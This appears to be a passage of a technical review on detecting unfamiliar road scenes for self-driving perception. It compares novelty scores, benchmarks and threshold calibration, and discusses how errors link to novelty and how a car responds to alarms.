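Instead of training a network to redraw known roads, engineers can use features from a network that somebody else has trained on a very large and varied collection of images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested four families of such networks:

- CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions.
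- DINO, which learned from ImageNet without labels.
- DINOv2, a successor trained on a larger collection.
- Grounding DINO, which learned to find objects that a text describes.

The networks turn each photograph into a list of between several hundred and about 1,500 numbers, called features. The networks' weights stay fixed, so engineers only have to fit a model to the features of the known images. The monitor also needs no access to the car's own perception network, which a supplier may keep secret.

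**Mean similarity** is the simplest of these models. If *f* is the feature list of a new image and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are those of the base set, the score is the average cosine similarity,

*c*(*x*) = (1/*n*) ∑ *f* · *f*ᵢ / (‖*f*‖ ‖*f*ᵢ‖).

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is low for novel images. A shortcut is to compare *f* with the average of all the known features, which takes one comparison per image instead of *n*. If all the feature vectors have the same magnitude, the shortcut ranks images in exactly the same order as the *n* comparisons.

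Average similarity works badly when the known roads form separate groups. Suppose half the base set is highways at (1, 0) and half is city streets at (0, 1). Another highway at (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 to the highways and 0 to the streets, so its average is 0.5. An unfamiliar road at (0.7, 0.7) has a similarity of 0.71 to both groups, so its average is 0.71. The unfamiliar road would count as less novel than an ordinary highway.

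**A Gaussian mixture** represents each group by its own bell curve. The density at *f* is

*p*(*f*) = ∑ *π*ₖ *N*(*f* | *μ*ₖ, *Σ*ₖ),

where *π*ₖ is the weight of group *k*, *μ*ₖ its centre and *Σ*ₖ its spread. With two equal groups centred at 0 and 10 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is about 0.2 at either centre and about 0.0000015 at 5, halfway between them. The mixture gives a low density to the gap that the average would treat as typical.

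**A normalising flow** can describe groups with more irregular shapes. It is a neural network that learns a reversible mapping from the features to a standard bell curve. The program looks up the density there and corrects it for how much the mapping has stretched or squeezed the space:

*p*(*f*) = *N*(*g*(*f*)) × |det *J*|,

where *g* is the mapping and *J* the matrix of its derivatives. In the version that Keser and colleagues used, each step leaves one part of the features, *x*₁, unchanged and transforms the rest to *y*₂ = *x*₂ · exp(*s*(*x*₁)) + *t*(*x*₁), where the functions *s* and *t* are themselves small networks.

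For example, suppose *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3, and the networks give exp(*s*) = 0.5 and *t* = −1. Then *y*₂ = 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The standard bell curve has a density of 0.242 at 1 and 0.352 at 0.5. The step halved distances in the second direction, so the density of the original point is 0.242 × 0.352 × 0.5 ≈ 0.043. The step is easy to reverse, since (0.5 + 1) / 0.5 = 3.

Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, mixtures and flows do not need to keep the base set in memory after fitting. The feature network accounts for most of the computation. On a data-centre graphics card, the larger Grounding DINO network processed about 16 full-size images per second, and the largest ResNet-based CLIP network processed about 31. At 16 images per second, a car at 130 km/h travels just over 2 m between images. This is ample for road layouts, though a car's computer is probably slower and also has to run other software.

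### Detection results from Cityscapes to India

Keser and colleagues tested these combinations on 12 datasets, with Cityscapes street images as the known data in nearly all cases. The results below are for one network from each family on Lost and Found, a dataset of obstacles on German roads. The first figure is the AUC and the second is the FPR95, which Keser and colleagues also define as the share of novel images accepted as known.

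| Features | Mean similarity | Gaussian mixture | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 0.94 / 24% | 0.94 / 23% | 0.88 / 37% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0.81 / 49% | 0.87 / 45% | 0.82 / 59% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 0.90 / 30% | 0.86 / 39% | 0.83 / 46% |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0.88 / 47% | 0.91 / 32% | 0.95 / 16% |

Grounding DINO with a flow has the best result in the table, while a nearest-neighbour score on the features of a segmentation network reached only 0.68 and 78%. However, the flow did worse than the mixture for the other three networks. The mixture figures may also be unreliable, because several of them are swapped with those for a one-class SVM in another table in the paper.

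The large training collections seem to matter. When Keser and colleagues used the same type of network as in Grounding DINO, but trained only on ImageNet, the flow's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.86. Features from autoencoders trained on Cityscapes did much worse, with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.77 across all scores. DINOv2's training data included Cityscapes images, yet it did not score highest, so familiarity with the test images probably does not explain the good results.

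The obstacles are supposed to be the only novelty in Lost and Found, but its streets also differ from those in Cityscapes. Because the score covers the whole image, some of the detected novelty could come from the streets. In another dataset, software inserted artificial objects into Cityscapes images, which left the streets unchanged. The FPR95 of CLIP with a mixture rose there from 23% to 53%, as one would expect if the different streets had made detection easier in Lost and Found. Grounding DINO with a flow did even better on the inserted objects, at 2%, although it might have picked up traces of the editing.

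The weather results show most directly how the surroundings affect the score. ACDC, another of the datasets, pairs images taken in bad conditions with images of the same places in clear weather. With Grounding DINO and a flow, FPR95 was 2% at night, 4% in snow and 35% in rain. The monitor rejected nearly all the night images, even though the road was the same in both images of a pair. To detect unfamiliar layouts, engineers would have to include night and snow images in the base set, because otherwise the monitor would flag nearly every familiar highway at night.

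On the Indian Driving Dataset, FPR95 was near zero for most networks. CLIP and DINOv2 reached 0%, Grounding DINO between 0 and 5%, and DINO between 7 and 26%. The Indian images show different streets, but also different vehicles, vegetation and weather, and they come from a different camera, so *r*, *e* and *c* in the notation above all change together. A monitor could achieve the same result by recognising the camera alone, so these figures do not prove that it can recognise unfamiliar roads.

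*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) classifies both BDD100K and A2D2, a dataset recorded in Germany, as out of distribution for a network trained on Cityscapes. The network performed poorly on BDD100K even though the two datasets have the same object classes. So a change of dataset can be enough to produce a high out-of-distribution score, even when the new images come from the same country or show the same kinds of objects. A useful control for the Indian result would be images of ordinary German city streets taken with the Indian dataset's camera.

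### Why distance-based scores led another benchmark

A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. The families were reconstruction, density, distance and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The novel images came from three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which deliberately change pixels to make a network fail. Distance-based detectors performed best overall, followed closely by density-based ones. Results from the other two families varied more.

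This seems to contradict the weak nearest-neighbour result of Keser and colleagues. One difference is that a weather transformation changes the whole image, while a piece of lost cargo may cover a small part of it. This cannot be the full explanation, because their nearest-neighbour score also failed on synthetic fog and rain, with AUCs of 0.57 and 0.42.

The features are a more likely cause. Keser and colleagues computed the nearest-neighbour distances in a network trained to sort Cityscapes pixels into classes. This training favours features that change little in fog, since a car in fog is still labelled a car. The network's internal values still contain some information about the weather, because GradNorm, a score that uses the same network's gradients, reached 0.98 on fog and 0.99 on rain.

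Mean similarity is also a distance-based score, and it reached 0.94 on Lost and Found with CLIP features, so distance itself is evidently not the problem. Keser and colleagues did not report nearest neighbours on CLIP or Grounding DINO features, so we can't tell from their results whether a flow is better than a nearest-neighbour search. We know only that their best combination beat nearest neighbours that used much less suitable features. The 2021 experiments on infrastructure images also suggest that the features matter, since LOF did far better on learned features than on pixels.

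Neither benchmark shows which method best detects unfamiliar road layouts. The 2026 benchmark's transformations changed the weather or individual pixels, but none changed the type of road, such as from a highway to a living street.

### Camera tests that change the type of road

BDD100K would allow such a test, because its images are labelled by scene (such as city street, highway or residential), weather and time of day. Most novelty studies have used it for other purposes. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) used images from highways, city streets and residential areas, but defined novelty by whether an image contained a rider, train, motorcycle or bicycle. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used a standard benchmark that likewise removes motorcycles, bicycles and trains from the training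 images.

Other studies include new types of road without measuring whether a score detects them. *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink, 2020) applied a network trained on city streets to A2D2, which also contains countryside and highway images. The study looked for unknown objects within each image, and A2D2 differed from the training data in its camera as well as its roads. *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (2022) always uses a simulated highway and tests whether other vehicles are in view.

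Kratz did vary the type of road. In his simulated data, a sunny highway was known and a sunny urban setting novel. For real images he used Dr(eye)ve, a collection of 74 five-minute driving videos. Sunny highways and countryside were known, and sunny downtown streets were novel. He compared three autoencoder-based methods:

- ALOCC, which trains a second network to tell original images from redrawn ones and uses its output as the score.
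- DSVDD, which maps known images close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it.
- GPND, which estimates the probability that an image comes from the known data.

For each method he also recorded the redrawing error of its autoencoder. The AUCs for the new type of road were:

| Score | Simulated urban | Real downtown |
|---|---|---|
| ALOCC, second network | 0.999 | 0.507 |
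| ALOCC, redrawing error | 0.999 | 0.705 |
| DSVDD, distance from centre | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| DSVDD, redrawing error | 0.997 | 0.948 |
| GPND, probability | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| GPND, redrawing error | 0.543 | 0.486 |

The simulated highway images came from a single drive, so the known images were very uniform and most scores easily separated them from unfamiliar ones. GPND's probability score ranked the two groups almost entirely the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.021. Reversing the score would fix this result, but it would then fail on fog, which it had detected correctly with an AUC of 0.955. In a real car, nobody knows in advance whether an unfamiliar scene will raise or lower the score.

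The 0.948 on real images is unreliable because of how Kratz divided the data. The known images were about 7,500 frames from five videos, sampled at five frames per second. He randomly assigned 6,000 of them to training and the rest to testing. About 96% of the known test frames must therefore have had a training frame 0.2 seconds before or after them. The downtown images came from three different videos. A network that had memorised the five training drives would give low errors on the known test frames and high errors on any other drive, even one on a highway.

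No published camera study seems to have soundly isolated the effect of road type, let alone road layout. BDD100K's image set would avoid the problem of neighbouring frames, because each image comes from a different video. A tester could use highway images in clear daylight as the base set, hold some back, and compare the scores of the held-back images with those of residential streets in clear daylight. Scoring highway images taken at night as well would show how the effect of road type compares in size with that of darkness. KITTI, whose recordings are sorted into categories such as city, residential and road, would hold the camera constant, but it has far fewer drives.

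The necessary sorting is simple, and *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) has already done it for BDD100K. To study how object detectors behave, it divided the images into city streets, highways and residential areas, each by day and by night. Its analysis of person detection included only groups with at least 200 test images and 500 visible people, which excluded both highway groups, probably because few people walk on highways. A score that separates residential streets from highways might therefore reflect the number of pedestrians rather than the road layout, even when weather and daylight match.

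To test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar layouts rather than road types, a tester would have to compare streets with similar surroundings, such as residential junctions with and without a roundabout. Wurst and colleagues' connectivity graphs could supply the layout labels if the dataset records where each photograph was taken. The tester could then use photographs to repeat the stricter experiment suggested for infrastructure images, leaving all roundabouts out of the training data and the base set.

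## Whether perception fails where the novelty score is high

Even a score that recognised every unfamiliar road layout would make a car safer only if its perception failed more often on those layouts. Anyone who uses novelty scores for safety assumes that it does, so that an unfamiliar input means an unreliable output. This is plausible, because networks learn from examples, but there are exceptions in both directions:

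| Novelty score | Perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | correct | The lane detector finds the clear lane lines of a straight highway. |
| Low | wrong | On an ordinary two-lane road, the detector follows a sealed crack in the asphalt instead of the lane line. |
| High | correct | A highway has five lanes, while the base set has at most four, and the detector finds all five. |
| High | wrong | At a small roundabout, the detector draws the lane straight across the island. |

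An infrastructure image does not show the crack, so no score computed from map data could flag that failure.

A novelty monitor can miss many perception errors even when novelty and error are strongly linked. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 images as novel, and perception fails on 30 of the flagged images and 45 of the other 900. The error rate is six times as high on the flagged images, at 30% compared with 5%. But 70 of the 100 flags are unnecessary, and 45 of the 75 errors occur without a warning. Discarding every flagged image would lower the error rate only from 7.5% to 5%.

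### Discarding the least familiar images

Keser and colleagues measured how filtering out unfamiliar images affects the performance of segmentation networks. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on images from the Indian Driving Dataset. They then ranked the images by familiarity, using Grounding DINO features and a normalising flow, and evaluated the networks on only the most familiar 75%, 50% and 25%.

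Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) measures the quality of the segmentation. For one class, the IoU is the number of pixels that both the network and the human label assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If the label marks 100 pixels as road, the network marks 90, and they agree on 80 of these, the IoU is 80 / (100 + 90 − 80), or about 73%. The mIoU is the average over all classes.

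| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

Discarding images by rank improves the results of all three networks at every step, although the monitor has no access to any of the networks. Discarding images at random would leave the results roughly unchanged, so the ranking contains information about errors.

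Still, the gain is small for the number of images discarded. Removing three quarters of them raises ResNet-50's mIoU by 5.8 points. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* reports that a comparable network with a ResNet-101 reaches an mIoU of about 81 on Cityscapes validation images. Compared with that score, ResNet-101 loses 35 points in India, and the strictest filter recovers about 5 of them.

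Mean accuracy improves even less. It is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over the classes. For ResNet-101, it rises from 65.10% to 66.54% when half the images remain, then slips to 66.42% when only a quarter do. The network still misses about as many of a class's pixels as before, so the last gain in mIoU probably comes from fewer pixels being wrongly assigned to a class.

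These filters are also far more lenient than an alarm would be. At the threshold used for FPR95, the same monitor rejects almost every Indian image. The experiment therefore ranks images that would almost all trigger an alarm, and does not show whether errors become more common near the threshold.

Keser and colleagues expect larger gains on a mixture of German and Indian scenes. This is likely, because the networks do much better on German streets than on Indian ones. But as in the detection tests, much of that gain could come just from recognising which camera took the image.

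### Using the network's own confidence

A filter that needs less computation would discard the images on which the segmentation network itself is least confident. Keser and colleagues did not compare against this filter in their main experiments. They did test whether entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability across classes, could identify novel images. It reached an AUC of only 0.60 on Lost and Found and 0.64 on synthetic fog. However, a network that segments foggy images accurately should remain confident on them, so entropy could be poor at detecting fog but still good at predicting errors.

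A network can also be confident and wrong. *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning* (Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pedestrian reflected in a car window. The network may detect the reflection as a pedestrian with high confidence because it has not learned to take the surroundings into account.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, who wrote the *Evaluation* cited above, tested a score based on the network's output. For each pixel, the network gives a list *o* of 19 values, one for each class. The researchers took training pixels that the network had labelled correctly and calculated the mean *μ* and covariance *S* of these lists for each class. The score of a new pixel is its Mahalanobis distance from the class that the network predicts:

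MD = √[(*o* − *μ*) *S*⁻¹ (*o* − *μ*)ᵀ].

For a single value, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If correctly labelled road pixels have an average road probability of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a pixel at 0.85 has a distance of 5. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same pixel would have a distance of 1. For several classes, the distance uses the covariance, which also accounts for class probabilities that tend to rise and fall together.

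The filter discards pixels whose distance exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that remain, and risk is 1 − IoU for those pixels. As an illustrative safety requirement, the researchers allowed a risk of at most 15% and demanded a coverage of at least 50%. They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes. The results for the one with a ResNet-101 were:

| Test images | IoU, all pixels | AUC | Coverage at 15% risk |
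|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 81.0% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 74.7% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 68.8% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

The AUC measures how well the distance separates correctly labelled pixels from wrong ones. On KITTI-360, recorded in Karlsruhe, the filter reduces the risk from about 25% to 15% by discarding only 6.5% of the pixels. On BDD100K, it has to discard nearly all the pixels to reach the same risk, and keeping half of them would leave a risk of 28.6%.

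The distance therefore works best on data where the network already does well. For PSPNet, another of the networks, stricter thresholds raised the risk on several datasets because the filter removed correctly classified pixels and kept misclassified ones.

Some of the measured errors may come from the labels. A2D2, for example, has a separate class for drivable cobblestones, and some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead. The researchers also set the thresholds separately for each image, between its smallest and largest distance. This gave the method an advantage it would lack in a car, since they call setting thresholds this way infeasible during operation.

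These results are a reason to prefer a novelty score that does not depend on the monitored network, at least for images far from the training data. They don't prove that such a score would do better, since nobody ran both filters on the same images. Researchers could settle this fairly easily by extending Keser and colleagues' experiment. They would rank the Indian images by the segmentation network's average confidence, discard the same shares as before and compare the mIoU.

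### How the link depends on the network

Ranjbar and colleagues (2020) compared each image's novelty score with its segmentation errors. They trained one network to tell each training image apart from the others, which gave every image a list of 256 features. They scored a new image's novelty as the Mahalanobis distance between its features and those of the training images. They trained both this network and SegNet, a basic segmentation network, on 729 BDD100K images taken on clear days.

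Ranjbar and colleagues then plotted the two measures for 100 more clear-day images and 115 night images. The night images were less similar to the training data and had higher segmentation losses. They conclude that novelty correlates with performance, but give no correlation coefficient for the plot.

The plot would slope upwards if every day image had a loss near 0.5 and every night image a loss near 1, even if the score did not predict which images had higher losses within either group. The actual losses at night varied widely, and the researchers suspect this is because some scenes were better lit. The experiment supports a warning about darkness, but it did not vary the road layout.

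In *Novelty-based Generalization Evaluation for Traffic Light Detection*, Shekar, Lake and colleagues (2022) divided novelty more finely. They cut the traffic lights out of the images, compressed each one into 32 numbers, and estimated how densely the training lights filled the space around each test light. They used these estimates to sort the test lights into low, medium and high novelty, then compared the losses of several detectors on 100 lights from each group.

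The loss rose more for some detectors than for others. On highly novel lights, the average loss was 0.59 for SSD, a fast detector, and 0.46 for Faster R-CNN, a more elaborate one. Two versions of Faster R-CNN, trained for 20,000 and 50,000 steps, had similar losses on familiar lights, but the loss of the longer-trained version rose steeply as novelty increased, perhaps because it had overfitted the training data. The loss of one version of SSD stayed nearly constant as novelty increased.

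A threshold that suits one version of a network may therefore be wrong after retraining, even if the images and their novelty scores stay the same. Shekar and colleagues used the novelty scores to compare detectors, by giving novel lights more weight:

*G* = ∑ *n*ᵢ(1 − *L*ᵢ) / ∑ *n*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the novelty of light *i* and *L*ᵢ the detector's loss on it, between 0 and 1. For example, a detector with a loss of 0.2 on a light of novelty 1 and 0.8 on a light of novelty 3 gets (0.8 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.35, although its plain average would be 0.5. On one dataset, with equal numbers of lights from each group, SSD had the higher accuracy, 0.65 compared with 0.60, but Faster R-CNN had the higher *G*, 0.33 compared with 0.23.

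The traffic lights with high novelty scores were mainly those with large bulbs, bright backgrounds or arrows, which were less common in the training data. The calculation leaves out false detections, because a light that does not exist has no novelty score. A similar test for road layouts would need another way to count falsely detected lanes.

### Mapping places the network has not seen

Stronger evidence about roads comes from online mapping, in which a network maps lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from the car's current sensor data. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that the standard tests mostly used places that were also in the training data. In nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, more than 80% of the test images were taken within 5 m of a training image. In Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities, the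 share was about 42%.

They divided both datasets again so that training and test areas did not overlap, then retrained the networks. The measure is mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 100. It rewards a network for finding the true lines without adding false ones, and a predicted line counts as correct if it lies close enough to a true one, with limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m. MapTRv2, one of the best camera-based networks at the time, had these results:

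| Test areas | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping with training areas | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Separate areas in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Separate districts or cities | 21.4 | 45.5 |

The original division of the data had rewarded networks for memorising places. A network trained on it correctly drew a side road that no camera could see. Training on more images of the same places barely improved results in new ones. When Lilja and colleagues used four times as many images from the nuScenes drives, mAP rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 points when the training and test areas were separate.

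Newer systems have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) adds aerial images to the car's sensor data and scores 84.4 on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 on separate areas. *SDTagNet* (2025), which adds information from ordinary navigation maps, reports scores 15 to 20 points higher on the overlapping version of Argoverse 2. Some researchers now treat separate areas as the normal test, as in *MapLightning* (2026).

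A poor map does not always lead to poor driving. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path, in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. In NAVSIM, a common benchmark for these planners, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. The researchers trained each planner once on the original training set and once on a set from separate areas, then compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes.

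The three planners that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when they had not trained in the test areas. A planner without sensors lost 1.5 points, so the different mix of training scenes may account for about that much of the other planners' losses. DiffusionDrive lost the most. It failed completely on 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%, and plans that left the road accounted for almost two thirds of its loss. Its loss was 6.9 points where a drive from the original training set had passed within 5 m in the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere.

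Poh and colleagues also discuss a contrary result from Löwens and colleagues, who left Pittsburgh out of the training data and found no drop for DrivoR, one of the same planners, on a benchmark that partly uses artificially redrawn scenes. Löwens and colleagues concluded that memorising places was unlikely to explain good planning. When Poh and colleagues left out Pittsburgh and tested on the recorded scenes, two other planners lost about 11 points in that city. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memory also helps on redrawn scenes, where the images no longer exactly match those from training.

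These experiments show that perception can fail in a new place, but a new place can have a familiar layout. A crossroads in an unvisited part of Boston may have the same lane connections as hundreds in the training data. An infrastructure image of it would then get a low novelty score, even though the mapping network might draw it badly. A monitor could catch this kind of failure by checking the distance to the nearest training drive, but it would flag every street in a city with no training drives.

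### Separating new places from new layouts

Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, propose a way to separate the two effects. For every test scene they compute the distance *d* to the nearest training scene on the ground and the difference *s* between its map and the most similar training map. To compare two maps, they pair up the lines and measure how far apart the lines in each pair are, taking the order of their points into account. Lines without a partner incur a fixed penalty *δ*:

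cost = (sum of the distances + *δ* × number of unpaired lines) / (number of pairs + number of unpaired lines).

For example, if two pairs are 1 and 2 m apart, one line has no partner and *δ* is 6 m, the distance between the maps is (3 + 6) / 3 = 3 m. The smallest distance to any training map is *s*, a nearest-neighbour novelty score with *k* = 1, computed from road geometry instead of pixels.

On the original nuScenes split, *d* and *s* have a correlation of 0.72, so distant scenes also tend to have less familiar layouts. Hubbertz and colleagues isolate the effect of place by comparing near and far scenes with similar values of *s*. To isolate the effect of layout, they use only the far scenes, sort them by *s* and fit a line to the network's typical error. For example, if the error rose from 0.6 m at *s* = 1 m to 1 m at *s* = 3 m, the slope would be 0.2. A slope of zero would mean that the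 error does not increase as layouts become less familiar.

This is close to how novelty scores for infrastructure images should be tested, because the score depends only on the road and the error comes from a real perception network. The test requires the true map of each scene, so it suits offline evaluation. Hubbertz and colleagues also report that networks do better when their training data contain more varied and balanced road geometries. This suggests that performance depends on whether the training data include similar layouts, as well as on whether they include the same place.

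*Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, changed the road layout directly. It tested networks that predict where another vehicle will drive from its past movement and a map. On the original benchmark, the best networks never predicted that a vehicle would leave the road. The researchers then altered the map, for example by adding a turn ahead of the vehicle, but left the road behind it and its past movement unchanged. In more than 60% of the scenes, they found an alteration that made the predicted path leave the road.

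Altering the roads isolates the effect of layout better than changing the city does, but the networks read the road from a map, so their failures are in prediction, not perception. The method also searched for alterations that cause failures, so the 60% is not a failure rate for ordinary unfamiliar roads. The researchers argue that the altered roads are realistic because similar ones exist. Training on them reduced the off-road predictions by 30 to 40%.

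A later paper, *Stay on Track* (2023), reduced off-road predictions on the altered roads by more than 90%. It adds a wrapper to existing prediction networks that expresses positions as distance along the lane and sideways from it. In these coordinates, a car that follows a bend moves in a straight line, so the network does not have to learn every bend separately. The wrapper would not lower a novelty score computed from an image of the road, so engineers have to measure the score's link to errors again whenever they change the system it monitors.

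## From a score to an alarm and a response

A novelty score has an effect only when it exceeds a threshold and an engineer or the car's software reacts. Engineers must choose that threshold before they know which unfamiliar roads the car will encounter.

### Setting the threshold from known roads

Familiar images are plentiful and novel ones are scarce, so engineers usually set the threshold from familiar images alone, as in the nearest-neighbour procedure described earlier. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) use a version called split-conformal calibration, which relies on held-out data. They call the share of known data that the monitor may wrongly reject a "false-exclusion budget". To apply this method to a novelty score, engineers would hold back *m* familiar images from both the base set and the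 encoder's training data, and sort those images' scores from lowest to highest. With a budget *ε*, the threshold is the score at position (*m* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

With 999 held-out images and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. Another image of a familiar road then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, provided the image comes from the same mix of roads and conditions as the held-out ones. The images have to be held out because a model tends to give low scores to the images it was trained on. A threshold based on those scores would be too low, and the monitor would reject too many familiar roads.

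The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets the engineers might have drawn. With only 199 independent images, the true rate for any one set is typically between about 2% and 8%.

Images from the same drive are not independent, so engineers should hold out whole drives instead of random frames. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They divided their training and validation images by runway, because images of one runway are so alike that a random split would leak information between the two sets.

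Their experiment also shows that a threshold can transfer badly to new places. One of their monitors measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. They give 1% as an example cut-off. Even if each check applied that cut-off at both ends of its range, the four together would reject at most 8% of images like those in training. On 2,212 test images from 79 other runways, the monitor rejected 19%. Some of those images lay outside the intended operating conditions, but the runway detector had handled most of the rejected images correctly.

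Calibration on familiar images does not measure how many novel images the monitor will catch. In Keser and colleagues' tests on Lost and Found, all the thresholds accepted 95% of familiar images, but they also accepted between 16% and 59% of novel ones, depending on the features and the score.

### What a 5% error rate means on the road

A camera that delivers 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every image is familiar and the monitor rejects 5% of them, it raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Cutting this to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 36,000. Split-conformal calibration needs at least 35,999 held-out images to set a threshold this strict, and the images would have to be independent for the guarantee to hold.

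Most alarms are false when novel roads are rare. Suppose 1% of images are novel, and the monitor catches 90% of them while rejecting 5% of the familiar ones. This corresponds to an FPR95 of 10%, which is better than most of the camera results on Lost and Found. Out of 10,000 images:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

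Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%. This share is the monitor's precision. If *π* is the share of novel images, *r* the share of these that the monitor catches and *f* the share of familiar images it rejects,

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

If novel images make up 0.1% instead of 1%, precision falls below 2%. In the original example, lowering *f* to 0.5% would raise precision to about 65% if the monitor still caught 90% of the novel images, but a stricter threshold normally catches fewer. The AUC does not depend on *π*, so a monitor with the same AUC can be useful in a city full of new streets but useless on a well-known commute. Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead when one class is much rarer than the other.

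### Averaging over time

The 1,800 false alarms would come in clusters. At 130 km/h a car moves only 3.6 m between images, so consecutive images show nearly the same scene. If an odd-looking bridge causes a false alarm in one image, it will probably do so in the next fifty as well. If each cluster lasts six seconds, the 1,800 false alarms form 30 clusters, or one every two minutes, which is still far too many for a car that brakes each time.

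Averaging the scores of the last *w* images smooths out brief peaks. If single scores have a standard deviation of *σ* and any two images in the window have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average is

*σ* √[(1 + (*w* − 1)*ρ*) / *w*].

Suppose familiar images score 0 on average and novel ones 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. A single familiar image exceeds the threshold 15.9% of the time. Averaging the scores of 10 independent familiar images reduces this rate to 0.08%, but if the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the rate is 8.9%, and averaging more images can't bring it below 7.9%. In a moving car, the correlation fades as the scene changes, so averaging over many images helps more than this, though much less than if the images were independent.

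Averaging also delays the alarm. When the car enters an unfamiliar road, a five-second average takes about two and a half seconds to climb from 0 to the threshold, which is halfway between the score's levels on familiar and unfamiliar roads. By then the car has travelled 35 m at 50 km/h, or 90 m at 130 km/h. The alarm may miss short features altogether. If the car passes an unusual merging area in two seconds, the average rises to only 0.8, which is below the threshold, and the alarm doesn't sound.

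The right averaging window therefore depends on what the engineers want to detect. The ten seconds that Sämann and Gross used for weather would be too long for a junction. Averaging scores computed in advance from a stored map adds no delay.

### After the drive

When engineers use the score to choose scenes for labelling and testing, a false alarm only wastes review time. At a minute each, thirty episodes from an hour of driving would take half an hour to check. That may be too much for a large fleet, but engineers don't need a fixed threshold for this task. They can rank the episodes by score and review as many as they have time for.

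Ferreira and colleagues say it is common practice in industry to store huge numbers of frames during operation. People, or software using other sensors or networks, label the frames afterwards, and engineers retrain the perception network on them. If the car keeps only frames that raised an alarm, engineers cannot find out what the monitor missed. Storing a small random sample of the other frames would let them estimate how much it missed.

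After a road is flagged, an engineer has to decide what was unfamiliar. The road may have a new layout, the map may contain an error, or the camera may have been dirty. Only a new layout is a reason to add to the test catalogue. Once the system has passed the test, the engineers can add the road to the base set, but they then have to recalibrate the threshold because similar roads will score lower. They also have to retest the old roads, because retraining can make a network worse at what it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

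### During the drive

The car has to respond to an alarm within seconds. It may slow down, ask a human driver to take over, or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the driving system itself brings the car into the safest state it can reach. This is usually a standstill on the hard shoulder, at the roadside or, failing that, in its lane.

Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors do not investigate the response to an alarm. Some machines can switch to a simpler controller that does not rely on the doubtful network, but it is hard to build one that can drive a car without camera-based perception. The usual responses are therefore a handover to the driver or emergency braking. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

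At 130 km/h, a driver who needs ten seconds to understand the situation and take over travels 361 m in that time. Braking from the same speed at 4 m/s², which is firm but short of an emergency stop, takes 163 m. An infrastructure image built from the car's own sensors shows only 50 m of road ahead. To stop within that distance at the same deceleration, the car could be going no faster than 72 km/h, even if it began braking at once. At highway speed, an alarm from such an image therefore comes too late for the car to do anything except slow down on the unfamiliar stretch itself.

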